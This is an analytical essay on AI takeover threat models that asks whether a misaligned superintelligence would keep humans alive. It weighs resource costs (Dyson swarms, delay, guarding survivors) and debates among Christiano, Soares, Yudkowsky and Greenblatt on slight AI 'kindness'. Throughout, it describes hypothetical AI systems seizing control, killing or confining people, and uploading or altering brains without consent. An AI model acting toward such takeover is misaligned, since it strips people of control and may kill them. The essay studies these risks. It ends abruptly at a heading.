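# Human welfare under a misaligned AI that keeps humanity alive

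## What it means for a misaligned AI to keep humanity alive

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of the world from humans. Researchers who worry about it have in mind future systems that plan better than people do, run in large numbers, and pursue goals their developers never intended. A takeover need not kill everyone, though popular accounts usually end that way. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes defeat as a state in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us, and a contained population would still be alive. Keeping people alive would probably use only a tiny share of the resources available to an AI that ruled the world, so humanity might survive even if the AI cared almost entirely about something else.

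How likely a misaligned AI is to keep humanity alive is a separate question from how good the survivors' lives would be. People arguing about either question often misunderstand each other because they use the same few words to mean different things.

### Misalignment and takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with an AI's objectives. An AI built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it misjudged a share price. Its designers didn't intend the loss, but the AI was trying to do what they wanted, so the fault lies in its competence. A misaligned AI may be perfectly competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

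By that standard, even a trivial flaw could count as misalignment. Takeover involves more serious misalignment. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt defines it as AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisations, where the AIs' goals go seriously against what their developers intended and no other group of humans controls them. The definition excludes power that AIs get by paying humans or trading with them, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deal. It also excludes worlds where digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

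*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to human disempowerment, in which AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, and humans lose influence without any abrupt seizure of power. The result may be much the same for the people living afterwards. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use "takeover" more broadly, to mean any transfer of the world's main decisions to AI, including one that humans chose and even one to an AI that wants exactly what humans want.

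### Sparing, and four outcomes it resembles

An AI spares humanity if, having taken over, it leaves at least a lasting human population alive, so it can spare humanity and still kill most of the people now alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, which in the strict biological sense means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Greenblatt counts it as extinction if, because of the takeover, every human is dead within 300 years of it.

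An AI that spares humanity can still cause what the field calls an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith uses that term, loosely, for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, and people can live through such an event. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint that could arrive "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of disempowerment. Humanity is *disenfranchised* when it loses its influence over where civilisation goes. People are *incapacitated* when they lose the capacity to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. Takeover disenfranchises humanity more or less by definition, but it may not incapacitate anybody, and much of the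 disagreement about survivors' welfare is about whether it would.

Rule by an AI that shares human aims also leaves people alive, but it differs from sparing. Growiec and Prettner call it "cornucopia" and model it as an AI that maximises the same welfare function a benevolent human planner would. Such an AI acts entirely for the sake of human flourishing, whereas a sparing AI makes a little room for humans while it pursues something else. The difference is one of degree. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, describes a case close to the line, in which AIs care enough to ensure humanity's survival and let it flourish within the resources they allot to it. The post compares this to how humans would probably feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We wouldn't want it to die out, even if we had no plans to give it the galaxy.

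A human group could also use AI to rule other people. An AI that reliably does what its controllers want will do so even if they are thoughtless or malicious, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the resulting concentration of power as a danger to weigh against misalignment. People ruled by such a group might be no freer or safer than people ruled by a misaligned AI. But the group would have human reasons for keeping them alive, so anyone trying to predict how they would be treated would study human dictators.

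Finally, an AI might keep people alive in a state worse than death. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely but says it could happen if, for example, somebody used the treatment of humans as a threat against a party who cares about them. These people would count as survivors in a headcount, but calling them spared would be perverse, and their lives would have negative value on any scale where death is zero.

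### Three forms of survival

An indifferent AI would endanger people mostly through its industry. An AI seeking energy and materials may boil the oceans, take apart the biosphere or dismantle the planet, and humans would die as a side effect. An AI with some reason to prevent those deaths has roughly three options.

- It can leave Earth largely alone and expand elsewhere. People keep the air, the seas and the places they know.
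- It can use the Earth and keep physical humans in a shelter or reserve. They keep their bodies, but they depend on the AI for everything their surroundings used to supply.
- It can scan people's brains and run them as *uploads*, meaning digital emulations that continue the person. They need computing hardware and no biosphere at all.

Greenblatt ranks these three forms of survival by the resources they require. Preserving Earth takes the most and uploads take the least, though all three need only a tiny share of what the AI would eventually control. An AI with a weak motive to keep humans alive might choose uploads, so an argument that it would keep them alive doesn't by itself show that it would preserve Earth.

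### Borderline cases

Greenblatt's definition of death is broader than a doctor's. If an AI scans someone's brain without asking, destroys the body and runs the emulation, the person survives only if they would be fine with this on reflection. Someone who has no objection to uploading itself, but would strongly dislike the life they get as an upload, counts as dead. If every human were uploaded this way and all of them would have refused on reflection, humanity would be extinct under this definition, even with eight billion emulations running.

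An AI with some leftover wish for human approval might alter everyone's brains so that they approve of it. Greenblatt counts such a change as death if it happens without informed consent and the person would consider it about as bad as dying, or if it effectively turns them into someone extremely different, such as a person with wildly different preferences. Their approval afterwards can't settle whether the change was that severe, because the AI caused it. Milder changes don't count as death, but deciding which changes are mild enough is a judgement call.

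Suppose the AI kills nearly everyone and keeps ten thousand people in an enclosure. Neither Greenblatt nor Sienicki and Sienicki would count this as extinction, and if the population lasts, it counts as sparing. For almost everyone alive at the time of the takeover, however, the outcome is death. Under the 300-year limit, the outcome is extinction if the AI lets the captives die out after two centuries, but not if they last four. The limit is therefore best read as a convention for asking about people alive now and their near descendants.

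These definitions also treat captives unevenly. An upload who hates their existence may count as dead, while a physical prisoner who hates theirs just as much counts as alive if the AI has not altered their brain. Greenblatt addresses the prisoner's case separately, remarking that some outcomes other than death are as bad as death or worse. That works for estimating fatalities. For judging how good or bad a takeover would be for people, it seems cleaner to count both as alive and give each life the value it has, which may be negative.

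Greenblatt does not count humanity as surviving if an AI kills everyone and much later simulates human-like beings with no causal link to people living today. If humans who could have carried on make an informed choice to stop existing, or to change themselves into something very inhuman, Greenblatt does not count this as the AI driving them extinct.

### How an economist compares the gamble with staying put

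Whether a risk of takeover is worth running depends on what happens without the AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease. Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means considering only the interests of existing people, and first counts years of life. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, if all goes well, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the only other possibility is that everyone dies at once, building superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to about 40 years.

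That 97% is an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of takeover at which developing the AI still has a higher expected value than not developing it. In his calculation, Bostrom treats takeover and universal death as the same event.

It also treats all years as equally good, at least to begin with. Growiec and Prettner instead imagine a benevolent planner who adds up human wellbeing over the whole future, once for a world with the AI and once for a world without it. The planner works with *flow utility*, meaning wellbeing per year, which depends only on consumption:

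u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

Here C is consumption in multiples of subsistence, so C = 1 means just enough to stay alive. The parameter θ is *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. As θ approaches 1, the formula becomes u(C) = log C, the natural logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich the person already is. Utility has no upper limit when θ is 1 or less, but when θ is above 1 it always stays below 1/(θ−1). With θ = 1.5, that limit is 2, and utility is 1 at 4 times subsistence, 1.6 at 25 times, and 1.8 at 100 times.

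The planner also discounts future utility, multiplying the utility of a year t years from now by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the *discount rate*. At a rate of 3%, a year of wellbeing 50 years from now counts about 22% as much as a year of the same wellbeing today.

The threshold depends heavily on θ. With a 3% discount rate, and an economy that grows by 30% a year if the AI turns out well, Growiec and Prettner's table puts it at about 45% under log utility and about 0.28% at θ = 1.5. (Their text mistakenly gives the second figure as 0.0028%.) People close to the upper limit of utility would gain little from even vast wealth but could still lose everything.

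The thresholds also depend heavily on the unit of consumption. The model reproduces the printed thresholds only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks like a yearly income in dollars with subsistence set at one dollar. If people today live at 50 times subsistence instead, the same equations at θ = 1.5 give a threshold near 9%.

Growiec and Prettner assign death a utility of zero and assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, so nobody in their model can be worse off than dead. Awkwardly, this also makes a life at bare subsistence worth exactly as much as no life. Utility depends only on consumption, so the formula does not account separately for freedom.

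Growiec and Prettner's "doom" includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, yet when they calculate the threshold they value immediate misalignment at zero, as though everybody had died on the first day. For a takeover, the result depends mostly on that zero. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that earlier growth models similarly assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, and leave out its incentives to harm or help them. But zero is the wrong value for the life of a person on a preserved Earth, or of an upload who is glad to be one. A better estimate requires knowing why an AI with all the power would spare humans, and what being spared would be worth to the people who live through it.

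## What sparing humanity would cost an AI

Arguments that an AI would spare humans usually start from the premise that it would give up little by doing so. This is roughly right for a patient AI without serious rivals. Popular versions of the argument are mostly about lost sunlight, but the AI's largest loss would probably be time.

### Sunlight

An AI that wanted a great deal of energy might build a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch most of its light. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than Earth is, they would shade Earth, and it would freeze unless the AI let Earth's share of the light through.

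That share is easy to work out. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread out over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth has radius R and blocks a disc of area πR², so it intercepts

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

With R at about 6,370 km and d at about 150 million km, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion.

A gap that small would have to follow Earth around its orbit. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap between them would soon drift out of line with Earth. A gap that tracks Earth is physically possible but would take effort, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

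A cruder design would leave a fixed gap along Earth's whole orbit. Seen from the Sun, this gap would be a thin ring around the sky, as wide as Earth appears from there, which is 2R/d radians or about 0.005 degrees. The ring would cover a fraction R/d of the sphere, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 100,000 times the area of the moving gap, because the ring includes every position Earth will occupy during the year.

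Both figures treat the Sun as a point. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so a ring-shaped gap at Mercury's distance would have to cover about 0.7% of the sphere to give Earth full sunlight. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors further out. Every free orbit around the Sun also crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so freely orbiting collectors would pass through the gap. To keep them from blocking Earth's sunlight, the AI would have to hold them in place with the pressure of sunlight, or fit them with thrusters so that they could avoid the line between Earth and the Sun.

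Collectors also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat Earth even if the gap worked. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that a sphere of solar cells would have to lie beyond Earth's orbit for the cells to stay cool enough to work and for life on Earth to survive. A swarm at that distance needs no gap, since it catches light that has already passed Earth, but it still warms the planet. Peters found that a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, built with the silicon available in the solar system, could generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. To capture the other 96%, an AI would need a different design, which would determine how much it would have to give up to protect Earth.

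A misaligned AI might not want to keep the Sun burning. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would value the Sun mainly as raw material for computers, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. If the AI dismantled the Sun, Earth would need artificial light, but fusing hydrogen to replace Earth's sunlight for another five billion years would use only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass.

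All these amounts are trivial for an AI that expects to colonise other galaxies. The Sun is one of more than a billion trillion stars within reach. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total resources in the long run, which is negligible next to what the AI would lose by waiting.

### Delay

Waiting reduces the resources an AI can reach because the universe is expanding, and each year a few more galaxies become too distant for a ship launched from here to ever catch. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion per year. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar figure with a rougher argument. The cosmos has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if its value decayed by more than about one part in 10 billion a year. On Ord's figure, a month's delay loses one part in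 60 billion.

Sparing people would slow an AI down because the fastest way to grow would probably wreck their habitat. All industry produces heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) cites a crude projection that, if energy use keeps growing as it does today, its direct heat would warm Earth by about 10 °C over 350 years. At 2% growth a year, energy use would double ten times in that period, increasing about a thousandfold. An AI economy that doubled every month would reach that level in ten months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers this kind of damage much more important than the Dyson swarm.

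The AI would only have to slow down for part of its expansion. In a discussion beneath his notes, Greenblatt describes a faster approach, in which the AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters. It then builds them and moves people in, pausing wherever its activities would otherwise kill them, and afterwards finishes the expansion. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and adds that people who expect AI to advance as explosively as MIRI does should probably estimate hours or days.

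Sparing the biosphere also means giving up some fuel. Soares points out that an AI could both burn the biosphere and harvest the Sun, and that a little extra energy early on might let its probes reach more galaxies. But all the living matter on Earth stores only about as much chemical energy as the Sun emits in a ten-thousandth of a second. Christiano considers the speed-up negligible compared with the delay from keeping Earth habitable.

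These fractions are tiny, but the totals are enormous. The expansion of the universe takes about three galaxies a year out of reach, so a month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, which could be tens of billions of stars. An AI that measured this loss in stars rather than percentages might not consider it small.

### Earth, shelters and uploads compared

Greenblatt estimates separately how much an AI would give up for each of the three forms of survival. The table uses Ord's rate of loss to convert these estimates between delays and shares of resources.

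| Form of survival | What slows the AI down | Delay | Share of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved Earth | Doing more of its early growth in space | Probably under a year, at most about three | Under one billionth |
| Physical humans in shelters | Building shelters and moving people into them | Probably under a month | Under about one 60-billionth |
| Uploads | Scanning people before their habitat fails | About two days | About one trillionth, perhaps less |

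The gap between the last two rows may be smaller than it looks. When a commenter questioned the estimates, Greenblatt replied that rounding people up for scanning and for shelters seem to involve comparable delays. Once people are in shelters, feeding and housing them would take almost no resources on this scale. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

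Uploads can take even fewer resources if the AI stores the scans without running them. Greenblatt counts a scan that is never run as a death, but thinks an AI with any motive to run some of the scans would do so, because the computing would use so few of its resources. The option in the bottom row would therefore give people actual lives, though perhaps lives that many would refuse if asked first.

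The resources an AI would need also depend on who else it wants to protect. One commenter on the notes observed that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as well as people. Saving those animals and their ecosystems would take much more work than sheltering eight billion humans.

### Guarding the survivors

Humans left alive might also endanger the AI. Soares argues that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked, and the second might be able to threaten the first. The AI could try to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever humans built next, or monitor people closely enough to stop every attempt, even as they tried to evade it. Soares thinks killing humans would be easier than either.

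Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests giving each person several superintelligent police officers, which would take only slightly more resources than keeping the person alive. Uploads would be easier to guard than bodies, since they would run on the AI's own hardware and would not need direct access to anything outside it.

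This seems to answer Soares only for an AI that has some reason to keep people alive. If the AI is completely indifferent, his argument works as long as guarding people takes more resources than killing everyone once, and over billions of years it probably would. For an AI with even a weak motive, Christiano's figure suggests that guarding adds less than a trillionth to the total resources needed.

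How much an AI would lose by sparing humanity also depends on timing. The AI would build a Dyson swarm late, when it is already rich and secure. People could do the most damage early on, when it has few resources and may still lose. Suppose leaving them alive at that stage raises its chance of defeat by one in a million. Its expected loss is then a millionth of everything it hopes to gain, which is a thousand times Greenblatt's upper figure for preserving Earth. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win.

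### When the price stops being small

An impatient AI would lose far more by sparing humanity. If it discounts the future at 3% a year, as Growiec and Prettner's planner does, it loses about 0.25% of everything it hopes to gain from a month's delay, roughly 150 million times what an AI that doesn't discount would lose. Even two days of scanning would lose it about one part in 6,000. To lose less than a billionth from a month's delay, it would need a discount rate below about 0.000001% a year, so the low estimates hold only for an AI with practically no preference for having things sooner. An impatient AI would also care little about galaxies that take millions of years to reach. The solar system would make up most of what it wanted, so the sunlight figures would start to matter again.

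Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An AI that wants its rewards soon has less to gain from a conquest that takes years, and more reason to accept a deal with humans. So AIs that do take over may be more patient than AIs in general, though not necessarily patient enough to spare humanity.

Competition between AIs could make sparing humanity just as great a sacrifice. If two AIs of equal size have economies that double every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up half the size of the other, with a third of the total instead of a half. The pause barely reduces what the two AIs will have together in the long run, but it reduces the share of the AI that paused by a third. If the larger AI can then defeat the smaller one, the smaller one loses everything. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason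 for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

Two AIs that can make binding agreements could avoid this by pausing together, which would leave their relative sizes unchanged. *On Eating the Sun* similarly contrasts AIs that coordinate, which can act like a single agent and might put off decisions that are hard to reverse, with AIs that compete, which are under strong pressure to turn everything nearby into machines at once. Soares doubts that there would be a long contest, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, racing adds little to what an AI would give up by sparing humanity, though an AI that won that quickly might have had little time to think about shelters before the industry was running.

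A very minor aim may also be neglected. Human organisations almost never pursue tiny goals unrelated to their main work well, even when the goals would take few resources, because somebody has to notice them, plan for them and see them through. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but allows that it could care slightly about humans, know that it did, and still never act on it. He estimates around a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because of impatience, racing or neglect.

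### Why a low price is not a reason to pay

In MIRI's *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky argues that humans wouldn't be safe just because sparing them would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. He is responding to people who say the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. That share comes to $77.18, and Arnault won't send it to you just because you ask.

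Arnault could easily spend $77 on a biscuit, but he would do so because he wanted the biscuit, not because he is rich, since people with far less money also buy things for $77. Yudkowsky isn't calling him stingy. Even if Arnault gave money away at random, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of that size before going broke, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things to spend $77 on. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement makes the same point with anthills. Most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest one well fed, but hardly anyone does.

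A big solar system is not enough to protect us. Suppose sparing humanity takes a fraction c of the AI's resources, and the AI would give up at most a fraction w to do so. It spares people only if w is larger than c. If w is zero, the AI won't spare them however small c is, unless c is also zero, and we can't learn w by estimating c more precisely.

But the analogy gives no reason to think w is zero. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies willingly spend far more than that on many things, including the environment and gods whose existence they doubt. Whether an AI would have any comparable concern for people is a separate question, and the amount of resources required does matter to it.

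Yudkowsky asks why anyone who could make an AI care about humans would still need the solar system to be large. A large territory helps if the AI cares only a little. If an AI controlled only Earth and set aside a billionth of its territory for humans, they would have about half a square kilometre. If it controlled as much of the universe as physics seems to allow it to reach, a billionth would be about fifteen galaxies.

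## Whether a misaligned AI would care slightly about humans

A patient AI might keep people alive even if it cared about them only faintly, because doing so would take so little of its resources. Christiano and Soares argued about whether to expect that concern in a long exchange beneath Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argues in the essay that broad goodwill towards other beings is part of the human inheritance, and that a mind can be very smart without finding it compelling. Christiano agrees, but he objects to a claim he sees behind the argument, that an AI would care so little whether people survive that it would use them for their atoms.

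### Christiano's argument

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean the share of its resources an agent would devote to helping existing weak agents get what they want. He is interested in tiny amounts, enough to motivate a trivial effort but not a big sacrifice. His argument has three premises.

1. Humans are kind in this sense. People care a little about what actual cows want, and don't merely like having cows around. Christiano thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weak agents.
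2. AI training could plausibly produce something similar. Models learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and treating people well is a good way for a model to succeed in training.
3. Keeping humans alive would take a billionth of the AI's resources or less, so an AI could be a thousand times less kind than we are and still do it.

Christiano reads Soares and Yudkowsky as roughly 90% sure that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth, which is a million times less than ours. He can't find an argument that supports so much confidence. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little about humans, but not an estimate as low as 10%.

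Cows are an awkward example, since people eat them. Christiano answers that we kill cows when it meaningfully helps us get something else, but wouldn't for an arbitrarily small gain. Kindness at this level therefore protects the weak only when protecting them requires giving up very little.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because it generalises from one species that happens to be kind. An evolved species might single out any of its own quirks and wrongly expect its AIs to share it. Christiano agrees that humans would be making this mistake if they expected AIs to share their interest in art. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, so human kindness is weak evidence but wasn't selected to fit the conclusion.

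He also thinks messy minds have more chances to be kind. If an AI has 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the wishes of weak agents, the probability that at least one is about those wishes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The probability could be far lower if the preferences all come from a common source.

Christiano summarises Yudkowsky's longer argument that kindness is rare as a list of about ten accidents of human history. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict each other. Christiano thinks the list weakens Yudkowsky's case, because if ten separate things each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have their own mixture, and a sum of many independent parts varies less from mind to mind than a single cause would. But if kindness needs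 all ten at once, it could be as rare as Yudkowsky thinks. Christiano judges that they add up, but nobody in the exchange tests this.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while we were fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He concedes that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability will stop being kind, but he thinks the argument fails if training doesn't penalise kindness.

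### Soares's reply

Soares calls the property "pseudokindness" because he thinks the word "kindness" implies too much. He grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts that it would find the right way. If the AI granted people's wishes, only the most careful people might end up alive and well. He also asks whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

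Soares also rejects the first premise. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would teach it friendship rather than fulfil its desires. On this view, human kindness is mixed with a wish to improve whoever receives it, so we haven't seen kindness without that wish arise even once.

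Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much harder than it is, because most people will try something else if the creatures they are trying to help hate it, and they don't need a theory of ideal preferences to avoid killing the creatures. Another participant remarked that a helper who is afraid of doing damage can always leave the creatures alone. Soares had in mind a slower process, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences might endorse every step they take and still arrive somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

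Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards the view that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it prefers, and that the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries instead that an AI of roughly human ability might share our idea of kindness but abandon it after thinking much harder. He compares this to how people stopped caring about the spirits that supposedly made plants grow, which happened because the concept stopped making sense to them, not because they became crueller. A superintelligence might similarly find no reason to favour minds that happen to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano doubts that humans would discard 99% of their kindness to existing agents, however long they reflected. Someone else replied that an AI with any kindness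 would avoid changes to itself that would horrify it. That reply covers changes the AI can foresee and dislikes, but Habryka is worried about changes it would approve of at every step.

### A fixed share or a weak preference

Christiano measures slight care as a share of the AI's resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes thinks it is a fallacy to infer from "slight caring" that an AI would give humans a slight percentage of its resources. This seems to be the most important disagreement in the debate.

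Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and the shop charges the same for both. You will spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Even if you like some variety, you might buy only your five favourite fruits, which leaves out apples if they are your tenth favourite.

The same reasoning applies to galaxies. If preserving Earth delays an AI by four months, the AI loses about one galaxy, which has roughly a hundred billion stars. Even if the AI values a preserved Earth as much as a million stars, which sounds generous, it still takes the galaxy, because the galaxy is worth 100,000 times as much to it. The fifteen billion other galaxies it can have don't change this comparison. Uploading everybody would cause a shorter delay, but even two days would lose the AI about 1.6 billion stars, so it would let people die unless it valued them more than those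 stars.

If an AI devoted a fixed share of its resources to people, even a billionth would be about fifteen galaxies, far more than it would need to preserve Earth.

These two kinds of care correspond to different utility functions. Let G be the number of galaxies the AI uses for its own purposes, and let v be the value it places on humanity's survival.

- With utility G + v, the AI gives up a galaxy for humanity only if v is greater than 1, meaning that it values humanity more than a whole galaxy.
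- With utility log G + v, losing one galaxy out of fifteen billion lowers utility by about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The AI saves humanity if v is greater than that, which is about a ten-billionth of what it would gain by doubling its territory.
- With utility (1 − s) log G + s log H, where H is the amount it gives to humans, the AI gives them exactly the share s, however rich it is.

Slight care is enough in the last two cases because the AI's other goals have diminishing returns. The commenter complains that people who expect slight care to save us have assumed diminishing returns without noticing.

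Greenblatt denies assuming this. By slight caring, he means that an AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when faced with the choice. He would call the peaches-and-apples case a "slight preference". He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep humans alive, since we just happen to be using the matter first. But he says people aren't like that, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

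The commenter answered that caring in proportion to wealth describes humans and minds made up of many competing parts quite well, but poorly describes a generic agent produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Another critic called it human-like *scope insensitivity*, a failure to care more when more is at stake, and argued that a general version would cripple a superintelligence.

That last argument looks too strong. An agent with logarithmic utility can plan well, and people can reason well while valuing their second million less than their first. On the other hand, developers don't train models on choices between galaxies, so training does little to produce diminishing returns on that scale. An AI would have to generalise from much smaller choices, and nobody knows how it would.

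Greenblatt's example may also show a third form of care. Someone who refuses to kill in exchange for a galaxy may be following a rule about what they do to others, without weighing humanity against the galaxy. An AI with such a rule might refuse to boil the oceans while people depended on them, but might do nothing to rescue people from another AI.

### Many small concerns

If an AI has many preferences, that strengthens both Christiano's argument and one of the arguments against him. Another critic of the notes suggests that an AI might care about humans but care at least as much about each of a nearly endless list of other things.

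If the AI with a thousand preferences gave each an equal, fixed share of its resources, humans would get a thousandth, far more than they need to live. With a trillion equal preferences, at least one would very probably concern humans, but its trillionth would be about enough to run humans as uploads and far too little to preserve Earth. If one dominant goal took nearly everything and a trillion minor ones split a millionth between them, each would get 10⁻¹⁸, too little even for uploads. The argument works best for an AI that has enough preferences for one to concern humans, but not so many that each one's share is too small to keep humans alive.

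An AI can sometimes satisfy several concerns with the same resources. If it wanted to protect whales and keep a record of its own origins, it could do both by leaving Earth alone. Soares argues, by contrast, that an AI will easily avoid spending even a trillionth of its resources on something if a similar option is slightly better. Resources that might have gone to humans could instead go to creatures that resemble humans but suit the AI more.

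Competition might also eliminate small concerns. If AIs build successors for many generations while fighting over resources, the population will come to consist of AIs that are good at acquiring resources. One participant in the debate thinks slight concern for humans is especially likely to disappear this way. Another replied that any AI interested in long-run power can compete just as hard now and act on its minor concerns later. That is a good answer for most concerns, but if the oceans were about to boil, humans would need help before then.

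### Care that harms people

An AI might care about humans and still want things for them that they would hate. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had about people. They compare such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change some things about them.

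Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still ruin their lives. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. It might put everyone's scanned brain in a simulation and never intervene, so that whoever masters the simulation first rules it until the stars burn out. They offer these as illustrations, and expect that an AI wouldn't come to care about people in this way in the first place.

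Alternatively, an AI that merely likes having humans around may be satisfied with something that only looks like them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that a plush toy can satisfy some of the desire for a pet.

When someone asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of enjoying its enemies' suffering, he said it was "totally plausible" for an AI's wishes about humans to conflict with ours. His estimate of a roughly 50% chance that a takeover kills billions already includes such cases. He denies only that complete indifference is the most likely reason people would die.

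Christiano thinks spite is less likely in AIs than in humans, because it's hard to see how it would help a model during training. His critic suggested that it could come from training AIs against each other, or from developers trying to teach an AI a sense of justice. The same critic worried that readers would take "50% chance of death" to mean a 50% chance of a small utopia. Christiano's argument doesn't support that reading, since an AI that is kind to humans can also have other, stronger preferences about them.

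Greenblatt estimates about an 8% chance that an AI causes many deaths because it actively wants to kill or transform people. He thinks an AI that picked up odd wishes about humans in training would probably, on reflection, come to care about something less specific than the condition of the people alive today. But reflection could remove kind wishes as well as cruel ones. It would favour humans only if respect for existing agents is a general principle that survives reflection, which Habryka doubts.

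### How likely slight care is

In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt estimates a 35% chance that AIs intrinsically care enough to use more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. At Ord's rate of loss, that share would cover a delay of about six months. It is easily enough for shelters, and enough to preserve Earth if the AI works quickly. Elsewhere in the discussion, he gives a roughly 50% chance that an AI would be kind enough to want humans alive, so the 35% is a rough estimate. It also excludes any AI that spares people in exchange for something from another party.

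The critic who raised the problem of competing concerns thinks the chance that niceness saves people should be at most about 25%, and would personally put it much lower. Soares said he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on the view that an AI's values would simply leave people dead. His later position with Yudkowsky sounds firmer. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

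Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different forms of care. Someone who expects the AI to give humans a fixed share of its resources needs to believe only that the share is big enough to keep people alive, which takes a billionth or less, whereas expecting a weak preference requires believing that the AI would value a powerless species above billions of stars.

### What current models show

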